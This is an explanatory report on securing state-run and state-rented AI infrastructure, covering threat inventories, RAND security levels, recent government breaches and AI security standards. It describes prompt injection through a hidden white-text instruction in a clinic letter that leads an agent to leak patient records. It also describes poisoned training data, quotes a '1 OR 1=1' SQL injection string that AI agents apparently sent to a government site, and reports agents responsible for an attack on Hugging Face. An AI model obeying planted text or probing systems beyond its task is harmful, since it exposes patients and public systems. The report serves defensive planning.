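# Securing national AI infrastructure against hijacking and data leaks

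## What national AI infrastructure is and how it can be hijacked or leak

National AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, networks, databases, models and AI services that a state owns, commissions or depends on for public functions. It includes a supercomputer that a science ministry paid for and the commercial cloud on which a tax office runs its chatbot. Hijacking means gaining unauthorised control of computing capacity, an account, a model's behaviour or an AI agent's actions. Data leakage means the unauthorised disclosure, deliberate or accidental, of records, prompts, logs or the model itself.

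Governments have protected computers for decades and have detailed rules for doing so, but they are still writing the rules for AI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, concludes that AI data centres still lack established security standards and best practices of their own.

### Three national programmes

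Britain's AI Research Resource runs two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities have used them for 414 projects and that the government wants the programme to reach twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. Isambard-AI ranks 15th and Dawn 117th in the November 2026 list of the world's supercomputers. National facilities meet only about 15% of the country's demand for advanced computing, and local clusters and commercial clouds meet much of the rest.

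India commissions its capacity from private companies. By March 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had gathered 38,231 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, a minister told parliament, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Fourteen companies won the bids to supply them, and a further round is to add 10,000, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). In that round the government will buy five years of GPU time and pass it on to start-ups and researchers. Officials also expect to encourage the suppliers to sell capacity worldwide, because Indian demand is still low. A state that buys capacity this way has to write its security requirements into contracts that cover machines it does not own and operators who may have many other customers.

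The American programme mixes the two arrangements. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. The executive order behind it, quoted in Lockwood's notes on the programme, also includes "secure cloud-based AI computing environments". *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that the first Genesis supercomputer, Lux, was live by November 2026. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is to host a much larger one, Solstice, with 100,000 GPUs.

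Governments' dependence on AI extends beyond these programmes. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that more than half of US federal agencies are adopting AI agents, and that there are over 440 public-sector uses in which an AI system's output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. Federal agencies have been moving their systems into commercial clouds since 2011, so much of what the government relies on is housed in data centres owned by private companies.

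### How an AI service works

An invented health service, with round figures for easy arithmetic, can show how the parts fit together. It holds 30 million patient records of about 2 kilobytes each, or 60 gigabytes in all, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Its AI assistant runs on a 1-terabyte model. Some 20,000 clinicians send the assistant 1 million requests a day, an average of 50 per clinician and about 12 per second. The computing centre also serves universities, whose researchers run their own projects on the same machines, much as British universities do on Isambard-AI.

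The model is a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error. For a large model, this process repeats for weeks or months. The final weights are saved in a file. If each weight takes 2 bytes, a common format, the health service's file holds 500 billion weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without having the training data or paying for the training.

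Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. A language model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, and the chips must read the weights again for each fragment. The weights therefore stay in working memory as long as the service is running, and so does the text of the requests. Encrypting the model file on disk does not protect the copy in memory.

The assistant needs retrieval, often called RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), to use information that the model wasn't trained on, such as a patient's blood test results from this morning. Software splits documents into pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in a database. When a clinician asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model with the question.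 Guo and Tomlinson note that these databases usually sit on an organisation's own IT systems or in a cloud. In the health service, patient data would move between systems thousands of times an hour in normal use.

An AI agent takes actions as well as writing text. Software around the model converts some of its output into commands, such as querying the patient database, booking a scan or sending a letter to a family doctor. The result of each command goes back to the model as text, and the model's next output determines the next command. A clinician may see only the last step.

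Security engineers have three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read the records, prompts and weights. Integrity means that nobody has altered this data and that the answers built on it are what they should be. Integrity can fail without an attacker. Guo and Tomlinson describe defective chips that pass factory tests and then return wrong arithmetic with no error message. Availability means that the service works when people need it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

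Hijacking and leakage mostly damage integrity and confidentiality, but the remedies often reduce availability. If the health service disconnects its assistant to stop a leak, about 12 requests a second go unanswered, some of them from emergency wards.

### What differs from an ordinary government data centre

Most threats to a tax authority's servers also apply to an AI centre. Guo and Tomlinson list authentication and faulty configuration among the main weaknesses of the AI gateway, the entry point through which requests reach a model, and both are familiar problems in older systems. New America, a US think tank, found that governments have mostly treated AI data centres as part of traditional ones, with no separate cybersecurity requirements. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out some threats.

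One is the model, a single file that takes a great deal of money and work to produce. A stolen copy works as well as the original. How much protection the file needs depends on who would want to steal it, and RAND's security levels grade these attackers from amateurs (SL1) to the most capable states (SL5). If the health service had started from an open model, which anybody may download, the only secret in the file would be whatever the service had added by training it further on its own material. That addition may still matter a good deal, because the weights can retain pieces of the records used in training, and Guo and Tomlinson point out how difficult it is to prove that they have not.

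Training also needs much faster networks than an office does, because it spreads one model over many chips that must constantly exchange corrections and wait for one another. Many of these networks let one machine read or write another's memory directly, with little involvement from the operating system, where security software normally monitors activity. At 400 gigabits per second, a rate that current network cards reach, the health service's whole model can move between machines in 20 seconds and the entire patient database in a little over one second. Guo and Tomlinson, who divide an AI data centre into four zones (access, management, computing and storage), regard the scale and speed of the traffic as a serious obstacle to logging and to detecting anomalies in real time. An alarm that takes a minute to sound is of limited use inside such a network. Getting the data out of the building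 takes longer, which gives defenders some time to respond.

The least familiar difference is how the software treats text. A conventional database stores a patient's letter containing the words "delete all appointments" as a string of characters. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the clinician's question and the retrieved letter as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. A prompt injection is text that exploits this to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. Attackers can similarly hide database commands in a web form in older software, but programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally complete fix. Guo and Tomlinson add that these models typically have to accept untrusted input, and that adequate access control is hard to apply to it. When the model controls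 an agent, a successful injection produces an action, which is why Guo and Tomlinson class agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

### Four kinds of hijacking

The most practical way to sort these cases is by what the attacker gains control of, since that determines what the defenders have to take back.

- Computing capacity: an intruder runs jobs of his own on the centre's chips, for example to train a model at public expense.
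- Accounts: someone with a stolen password or access key acts as a clinician, an administrator or a program.
- Model behaviour: an attacker changes the training data, the weights or the text that the model reads, so that it gives the answers he wants, such as recommending one company's drug.
- Agents: an attacker's text causes an agent to query, send or delete things, using permissions that the operator gave it.

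Recovery depends on what was compromised. An administrator can cancel a stolen password in minutes, but a model trained on poisoned data (data altered to plant an error or a hidden behaviour) may need retraining or replacement. Somebody must first notice the problem, which may be hard because the model's file opens normally, the service stays up, and most of the answers may be good.

One kind of hijacking tends to lead to another. An administrator's account can give an attacker access to the chips, and from there to the weights, so a requirement that covers only the model or only the network tends to miss the route an attacker would take.

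### Four routes of leakage

Leaks are easier to sort by the way the data gets out.

- Exposed stores: a database, backup or log is open to people who should not reach it, often because someone configured it wrongly.
- Intruders and insiders: a person or an agent with access, whether stolen or legitimate, copies the data out.
- The model's own answers: the model repeats a record that it memorised in training or retrieved for the wrong person, or it answers so many questions that an outsider can train an imitation on the replies.
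- Shared hardware: one user's job picks up what another's left in a chip's memory, or infers it from side effects such as timing.

Logs usually get too little attention as a possible source of leaks. Operators often have to record requests and answers for security and audit, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, and in a hospital those requests are full of names and diagnoses. If a request and its answer together take up 4 kilobytes, the health service's log grows by 4 gigabytes a day and becomes larger than the patient database in 15 days. The log is meant to help detect leaks, but it is also a second store of patient data, probably with fewer people looking after it.

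Shared hardware raises a problem of trust as well as a technical one. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way dilemma in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator has to protect the centre from code that either might bring in. The health service is both a user and a model owner. It has to trust an operator who also admits hundreds of university researchers and who cannot inspect everything that runs without reading patient data. One danger is that, if a GPU's memory is not cleared between jobs, it may still hold fragments of one user's work when the next user's job begins.

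It is hard to say how often each route leads to a breach. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as those by outsiders, but it also notes that data centres have no general duty to report physical intrusions and rarely do so. The surveys are a good reason to take insiders seriously, but they are not a basis for dividing a security budget.

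A real incident can fall into more than one category. Suppose a letter from an outside clinic reaches the health service containing a line of white text on a white background that tells any AI system to look up other patients and include their details in its reply. A clinician asks an AI agent for a summary, and the agent retrieves the letter, runs the queries and sends the reply to the clinic. The attacker has hijacked an agent and obtained patient records without stealing a password or breaking into a database, and the log shows an authorised program making permitted queries.

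## Listing what to protect and deciding which attackers to withstand

A security requirement protects a particular thing against a particular attacker, so whoever writes one first needs to list what the state holds that someone could steal or alter, and who might try to do so.

### Making the inventory

A simple way to start is to follow one record and write down every place where it leaves a copy. In the invented health service, a patient's blood test result begins in the main database, and that night a program copies it to a backup. A doctor quotes the result in a letter, which goes into a collection used to train the model. The retrieval software also cuts the letter into pieces and stores them for searching. When a clinician asks about the patient, the software adds the relevant piece to a prompt, the prompt is saved in a log, and the log is backed up too. The result is now in at least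 six places, and the model's weights may have retained it as well.

Repeating this for a few kinds of record produces most of the inventory:

- Raw records: the 60-gigabyte patient database.
- Training sets: extracts that engineers cleaned and copied in order to train the model. These often stay on a project's own storage after the project ends.
- Weights: the finished 1-terabyte model file.
- Checkpoints: copies of the weights that the training program saves along the way, so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. One a day for a month makes 30 files, and the later ones are nearly as good as the finished model.
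- Search indexes: the lists of numbers used in retrieval, usually stored beside the text that they represent.
- Prompts and logs: about 1.5 terabytes a year.
- Credentials: passwords, access keys and certificates. They take up almost no space and open everything else.
- Backups: second copies of all of the above, including records that staff have since deleted from the original.

For each asset, the list should record its owner, location, deletion date, and the people and programs that can read or change it. An asset without an owner is itself a security problem, because nobody will notice when it leaks.

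*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, introduced the five security levels. It singles out weights because they combine everything that went into making the model, and cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to guard than some other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's design, but the weights fill terabytes and few people need to read the whole file.

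RAND leaves out published models, reasoning that guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. That is true for theft, but guarding a copy against tampering is still useful. If the health service runs an open model, an attacker could do a lot of harm by changing the copy that clinicians use.

The know-how that makes AI systems better is also valuable, and it is held in conversations and people's memories as well as in code and documents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach to this know-how and identifies 44 ways of attacking it. The paper notes that some insights fit into a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen. A health ministry that adapts other people's models probably has few secrets of this kind, but a national laboratory that trains its own may have many and should list them.

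### Why a model should inherit the label of its training data

Governments label information by how much damage its disclosure would do, and use the label to decide who may see it. A model's weights can retain pieces of its training data, so a model trained on restricted records should carry the label of the most restricted record until tests justify a lower one.

Testing can lower the suspicion but rarely removes it. Suppose the health service trains its model further on 2 million hospital letters. Testers pick 10,000 of them at random, try to make the model recite each one, and fail every time. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true share of recoverable letters is below 3 in 10,000, which still allows for up to 600 of the 2 million. The estimate also covers only the methods the testers tried, and a thief who has copied the weights can go on trying others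 for years.

This rule can classify models too highly. A handful of restricted letters in a huge training set would keep universities from using a model, and officials who have to handle everything as secret tend to become careless about all of it. The best solution is to keep restricted records out of training and let the model retrieve them when it needs them. The weights can then carry a lower label, and the restriction stays with the search index, where the service can control access record by record. If training on restricted records is unavoidable, a named official should decide when the tests are good enough to lower the label. Checkpoints should follow the same rule as the finished weights.

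### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them and defines each security level by the attackers it should probably stop.

| Attackers | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
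| Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state agencies, in ordinary operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The steps between security levels are uneven. Going from SL4 to SL5 means defending against an attack with ten times as many people, a hundred times the money, and skills years ahead of anything public.

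The scale rests largely on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and asked them which attackers could carry out which attacks. Its scores are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND also describes the five classes as thresholds on a continuum, so whether a particular criminal gang is SL3 or SL4 is not worth much debate.

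RAND's scale has two limits for government use. RAND designed it for the theft of model weights and excluded training data, tampering and loss of service, so a health service that uses it for patient records is applying it to a problem it wasn't designed for. The scale also measures attackers by people, months and dollars, and AI tools now change how much an attacker can do with each.

### Who attacks government systems now

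Canada has confirmed more than most governments. On 30 November 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) disclosed several weeks of unauthorised activity on federal networks. A day later the foreign minister, Anita Anand, said that one breach had compromised about 125,000 documents and affected some 4,600 people and organisations (Caruso-Moro and Niari, *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack*, 2026). The documents came from a platform that handles applications to export controlled goods and technology. Xinhua's *Canada says 125,000 government files affected in cyber breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to 25 November. The defence minister said that the attackers had stolen data, according to Associated Press' *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026).

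AI's role is less certain. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote that the activity "appears" to come from attackers using AI-enabled tools, but it named nobody. It explained that such tools can link the stages of an attack and repeat them against many targets. The weaknesses are mostly well known, but attackers find and use them sooner, which leaves less time to repair them. If this is right, a small criminal group can now attempt what RAND's table assigns to a larger one, and a security level chosen in 2024 may now protect against less. Bell, Canada's largest telecommunications company, was more definite about its own case, confirming on 17 November that an "agentic threat actor" had entered its internal systems and exposed customers' contact details and account numbers, Xinhua reported.

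In the United States, much of the information comes from unnamed officials. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes an intrusion into a system that the CIA and at least two other agencies use to analyse public material. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, also cites a source who confirmed the breach and another who said it had not affected classified systems. Unclassified systems of this kind can still hold data bought from commercial vendors, which may reveal a great deal once somebody combines it.

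Some of the officials suspect China, partly because the intruders seem to have used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released to the public in July. This is weak evidence, because anybody can download the tool and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses around the world. The Straits Times reports that the investigators do not know who was responsible. The general claim that state hackers use AI has better support. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Google's analysts described Chinese and North Korean groups using AI to sift stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

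The FBI's national crime database, which police forces across the country share, appears to have been hacked. ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026) relied on an unnamed source, but President Trump appeared to confirm the hack in a television interview, and the director of national intelligence said that the bureau had "an incident". Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*, counts the hack as the second in recent months. He also lists a leak of personnel records at the Department of Homeland Security and, citing unnamed sources, a break-in at Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform.

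Other events may not have been attacks. The Treasury's financial crimes office took some services offline after what Ma calls a possible cyberattack. Officials denied that hackers had caused a days-long failure of the National Security Agency's classified network in November, and they blamed router maintenance for a nationwide grounding of aircraft. *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) reports that officials had not cited any wider attack connecting the Treasury, CIA and FBI incidents. It would be a mistake to treat all these events as one campaign.

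The confirmed cases are enough for the health service to decide what to protect and which attackers to withstand. Intruders are reaching the ordinary stores of documents and personal data that a government AI assistant would search, and some of the likely suspects are states. The reports do not show that anyone has recently stolen the weights of a government's model.

### Intruders that nobody sent

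RAND's table covers attackers who want to break in, but AI agents can also use government websites in ways their developer did not expect, as OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company's agents went to two sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and to Census Bureau data. OpenAI found that everything the agents took from the SEC was public, and it found no use of SEC credentials and no changes to the commission's systems. Most of the activity it had reviewed was agents looking up facts to answer questions.

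Other agents went further. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, examined public web archives and found more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on a single day, 17 June. In one request, an agent had added "1 OR 1=1" to a state's number. This old trick adds a condition that is always true, so a badly written database returns every row instead of one. The attempt failed. The requests matched a question from a standard test of web research, about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states, so it seems the agents were looking for a statistic and nobody had given them a hacking task.

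Cable and colleagues found a similar pattern at Canada's national archives, where 13 of 899 requests carried attacks, apparently to look up divorces from 1905 to 1911. They do not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI, and they did not find that an agent had obtained anything private in either case. Agents have succeeded elsewhere. OpenAI said in July that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials think ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into government networks.

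An agent of this kind is hard to place on the scale. It has no motive to attack the health service, so a list of enemies would miss it, but it may be as persistent as a professional. The 200,000 requests to the Department of Education equal a fifth of the health service's daily traffic. Any system reachable from the internet should therefore meet at least SL2, even if nobody can think of a reason to attack it.

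### Choosing levels for the health service

The choice of level depends on what an attacker would gain. An SL4 operation costs up to $10 million, or about 33 cents for each of the 30 million patients' records. These include the records of ministers, soldiers and intelligence officers, so a foreign agency could reasonably think the operation worth the money. The health service therefore aims for SL4 against theft of the whole database. It cannot promise SL4 for every record, because 20,000 clinicians have to open records all day and one of them may be bribed or careless.

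| Asset | Harm if leaked | Harm if altered | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Exposes the diagnoses of 30 million people, who cannot change them as they would a password | A wrong allergy or blood group leads to the wrong treatment | SL4 |
| Training set of 2 million letters | Same harm to the patients in the letters | The model learns a planted error | SL4 |
| Weights and checkpoints | A thief can search for memorised letters without limit | Clinicians everywhere receive bad answers | SL4, or SL3 once tests justify it |
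| Search index | Exposes the text of the records | The assistant retrieves a planted document | SL4 |
| Prompts and logs | Exposes names, diagnoses and clinicians' questions | An intruder erases his tracks | SL4 |
| Credentials | Opens whatever the account can reach | Locks staff out or creates a false account | That of the most sensitive asset they open |
| Backups | Same as the original | Leaves no clean copy after an attack | SL4 |
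| Published treatment guidelines | None | The assistant recommends a wrong dose to many patients | SL3, against tampering only |
| University research projects | Costs researchers their unpublished work | Produces false results | SL2 |

The table needs separate columns for leaks and alterations. If it rated only secrecy, the guidelines would be marked as not worth protecting because anyone can read them, yet changing a dose in them could kill people.

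The university projects need only SL2 on their own, but they run on the same machines as the assistant. If an attacker can get from a project to the patient data, he will enter through the project, which is less protected. Either the service must separate the projects from the assistant well enough to withstand an SL4 attacker, or the projects must meet SL4 themselves.

Another drawback of borrowing RAND's levels is that RAND counts on the size of a large model to make theft slow and easier to spot. The patient database is about one-seventeenth the size of the model, so if a limit on outgoing traffic meant that copying out the weights took 100 days, copying out the database would take only about six. The health service has to reach the same level for small assets by other means.

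### Whether to aim for SL5

No row in the table asks for SL5. A draft standard for that level appeared in March 2026: Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. They assume the attacker at the top of RAND's scale, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. Their main case is an AI company close to automating its own research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage. The draft covers five streams of work:

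- Network: the most valuable models run on a network with no outside connection.
- Physical: buildings follow the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and double doors that admit one person at a time.
- Machine: AI chips run only approved code and decrypt data only inside the chip. Current products fall short, and their makers do not promise protection against someone who physically attacks the hardware.
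- Personnel: staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper checks and closer monitoring at each, and critical operations need two people's approval.
- Supply chain: buyers inspect components for tampering, and screen outside data for hidden attacks before it reaches a model.

This first version deliberately concentrates on whatever takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves most ordinary high-security controls to later revisions. It also has no measures aimed specifically at an AI model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out, though Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider and expect many of the other defences to help. They admit that nobody can yet reliably detect hostile content that a sophisticated attacker has put in training data.

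The argument for SL5 is mainly about time, because a chip with new security features takes years to design and a finished data centre is difficult to rebuild as a shielded one. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A state that expects to own a model that would justify a billion-dollar attack would have to start now.

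Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research know-how at the top two levels will require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. The health service could not operate under such rules. The draft places every network access point inside a secured zone that only people with the highest vetting may enter unescorted, so each ward computer would need such a zone around it. An investigator who could clear 50 people a year would need 400 years to vet 20,000 clinicians.

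Even a company willing to pay may not succeed. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the closest that private employers can get to government clearance, but leave open whether it is enough against a state. Governments may have to help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. A publicly run centre has an advantage because the state can use its own clearance system for the staff. A country that rents its computing from private suppliers, as India does, would have to extend that system to the suppliers' employees or accept a lower level of security.

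SL5 therefore makes sense for only a few government facilities, such as a national laboratory that trains frontier models. For most public services, the money would do more good if spent on giving neglected logs and backups the level of protection that the records in them require. A ministry that is unsure whether its new centre will one day hold a frontier model should decide before construction starts, while shielded rooms and separate networks can still be included in the design.

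## Turning laws and standards into requirements that can be checked

After choosing its security levels, the health service has to find out which rules already apply to it and turn them into requirements that an inspector can test. Rules can be binding by law, which applies to everyone it covers, or by contract, which can make a voluntary document compulsory for whoever signs. Much of the guidance written specifically for AI security is not yet binding in either way.

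### American standards

The main American document is SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a short instruction, often with a blank to fill in. For example, one requires an organisation to disable any account that has been inactive for a period the organisation chooses. NIST also publishes three selections from the catalogue, called baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. The high baseline has 370 controls.

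Federal agencies must apply the SP 800-53 catalogue to their ordinary systems, while national security systems follow separate rules. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the catalogue also binds contractors, through federal purchasing regulations and through FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. FedRAMP High, the strictest level for unclassified data, has 410 controls, which an outside assessor checks. The US military has its own scale for clouds, and the top level, Impact Level 6, covers information classified up to secret. Patient records are sensitive but unclassified, so FedRAMP High is the nearest American match for the health service. Both schemes share SP 800-53's gaps on AI because they build on it.

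NIST intends to fill those gaps with control overlays, which adapt the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST says an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values the catalogue leaves blank. For example, an AI overlay might set the limit in the control on inactive accounts to seven days for any account that can read model weights. NIST plans five overlays, for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. It hoped to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. The health service's assistant needs the overlays for generative AI and agents, so the health service will have to write its own version for now. The finished overlays will be optional.

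Two other drafts would be even less useful to an inspector. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) sets out priorities for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and withstanding attacks that use AI. It describes outcomes to aim for and leaves the controls to other documents. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* gives the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that discussion of the draft raised the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms.

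The other is SP 800-239, the July 2026 draft on AI data centres by Guo and Tomlinson, on which comments closed on 25 September. It is voluntary outside government and covers only the computing environment. A related project will cover buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff. In its alert, Wiley Rein says it expects the final version to reach federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. It adds that the draft treats security as a duty shared by operators, users and model owners but focuses mostly on operators. The draft will not settle who does what, so a health service that rents part of a centre should put this in writing.

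### From AI to SI

A change in terminology has made these documents harder to find. The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October but did not change earlier publications, so the project now appears under both names.

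*AI by any other name?* (Dickey) points out that the order did not change existing legal definitions. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), and that period ended on 28 November. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still used the old term.

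AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, so a supplier whose contract requires it to secure "super intelligence" could argue that it runs no such system. The simplest protection is for the contract to cite standards by number and version and to name the systems it covers.

### Rules in other countries

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Status |
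|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resistance to poisoned data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality | Originally due to apply from August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 for many systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Duties began in August 2025 |
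| EU NIS2 Directive | Most larger operators in important sectors, including health, cloud services and data centres | Ten kinds of security measure; a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 | Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late |
| UK code of practice for the cyber security of AI | Nobody | 13 principles, from design to disposal | Published in January 2025 |
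| ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard | Nobody, unless a law or contract cites it | The British code's principles, as detailed provisions | First issued as a technical specification in April 2025, then raised to a full standard |
| China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme | Network operators in China | Grading of each system from 1 to 5, with regular outside tests from grade 3 | In force; the Cybersecurity Law behind it gained a provision on AI in January 2026 |

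The binding rules are often the vaguest. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and Article 55 an "adequate" one, neither of which an inspector can measure. The 24-hour warning in NIS2 is much easier to check, since an inspector only has to compare two timestamps. A hospital assistant can count as high-risk under the AI Act, for example if it is a medical device or triages emergency patients. A buyer in the EU should require compliance from the first day of service, regardless of when the high-risk rules finally take effect.

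The British government designated data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026), but the duties for operators are not yet in force. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT under the country's network security regulations. Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* calls the bill a much more limited overhaul than NIS2. The House of Commons was considering amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, operators will have to wait for secondary legislation and codes of practice, as Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains. A ministry that signs a contract this winter therefore has no detailed British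 rule to copy into it.

Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). Data centres that need at least 10 megawatts for their computing equipment will require a licence, as will cloud providers that earn an average of S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres cross the thresholds. Licence holders must protect their services physically and digitally, plan for disasters, and report certain incidents to the regulator. Subsidiary legislation and codes will set out the details.

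Power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how sensitive the data is. If a GPU and its share of the other equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, 10 megawatts can run about 6,700 GPUs. The health service's assistant might need only a few hundred, so a centre built just for it would fall below the licence's power threshold despite holding 30 million patient records. Singapore could still regulate such a centre under its Cybersecurity Act, which covers critical systems in healthcare. A country that copied the licence without a similar act would leave such centres uncovered.

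### Where existing standards fail in AI training clusters

A buyer who finds no AI rule to copy will probably fall back on a general security standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis published in February, examined how well the common ones fit a data centre that trains frontier models. They included SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an audit scheme that many cloud companies use. It found that none of them was made for this purpose, and that several of their assumptions fail:

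- Traffic: ordinary standards rely heavily on inspecting what enters and leaves a network, or passes between its parts. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between chips, over a network that has no point at which to inspect it.
- Management: each server has a small controller through which administrators can restart it or replace its basic software. An intruder who reaches the network of controllers can spread across the whole cluster.
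- Suppliers: every accelerator, network card and switch runs software of its own that the buyer has to trust. Few companies make this equipment, so the buyer has little power to demand changes.
- Checkpoints: existing standards do not protect these copies of the model well enough.
- Response: monitoring tools from office networks may not keep up with the traffic, and stopping a cluster is expensive. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a day's pause for 10,000 GPUs costs $480,000.
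- Buildings: a capable state might try to pick up stray signals from the equipment. Outside classified sites, data centre standards rarely call for enough protection against this.

The analysis also found no common vocabulary for events such as stolen weights or a sabotaged training run. Two operators could suffer the same attack and report it differently, which would make it hard for a regulator to see a pattern.

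The Foundation for American Innovation nevertheless recommends overlays as the main route to standardisation. It argues that the old standards work well for their intended uses and that many of their controls still apply. With an overlay, a centre can start from the high baseline of SP 800-53 and record where its AI equipment needs a different measure. Inspectors also don't have to learn a new system, and many contracts already cite SP 800-53.

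The best argument for a new standard is that an overlay can adjust a control but cannot make the hardware support it. If there is nowhere to inspect traffic between chips, rewriting the requirement to inspect it will not help. The gap analysis accepts that some problems need new mechanisms and offers its near-term advice as an interim measure until there is an AI-specific standard. NIST's slow progress also suggests that overlays take longer to write than one might expect. An overlay is still the better choice for a centre that needs requirements now, provided that it lists the controls that nobody can yet meet and names a substitute for each. For traffic between chips, the substitute might be a strict limit on what can leave the cluster.

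The findings don't transfer perfectly to the health service, because the analysis covers centres that have one owner and only train models. The health service mostly runs a finished model and shares its machines with universities. NIST's overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234, may be a useful second source, since scientific computing centres have always had many users. Guo and Tomlinson plan to draw on it for their guidelines.

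### Principles and the evidence for them

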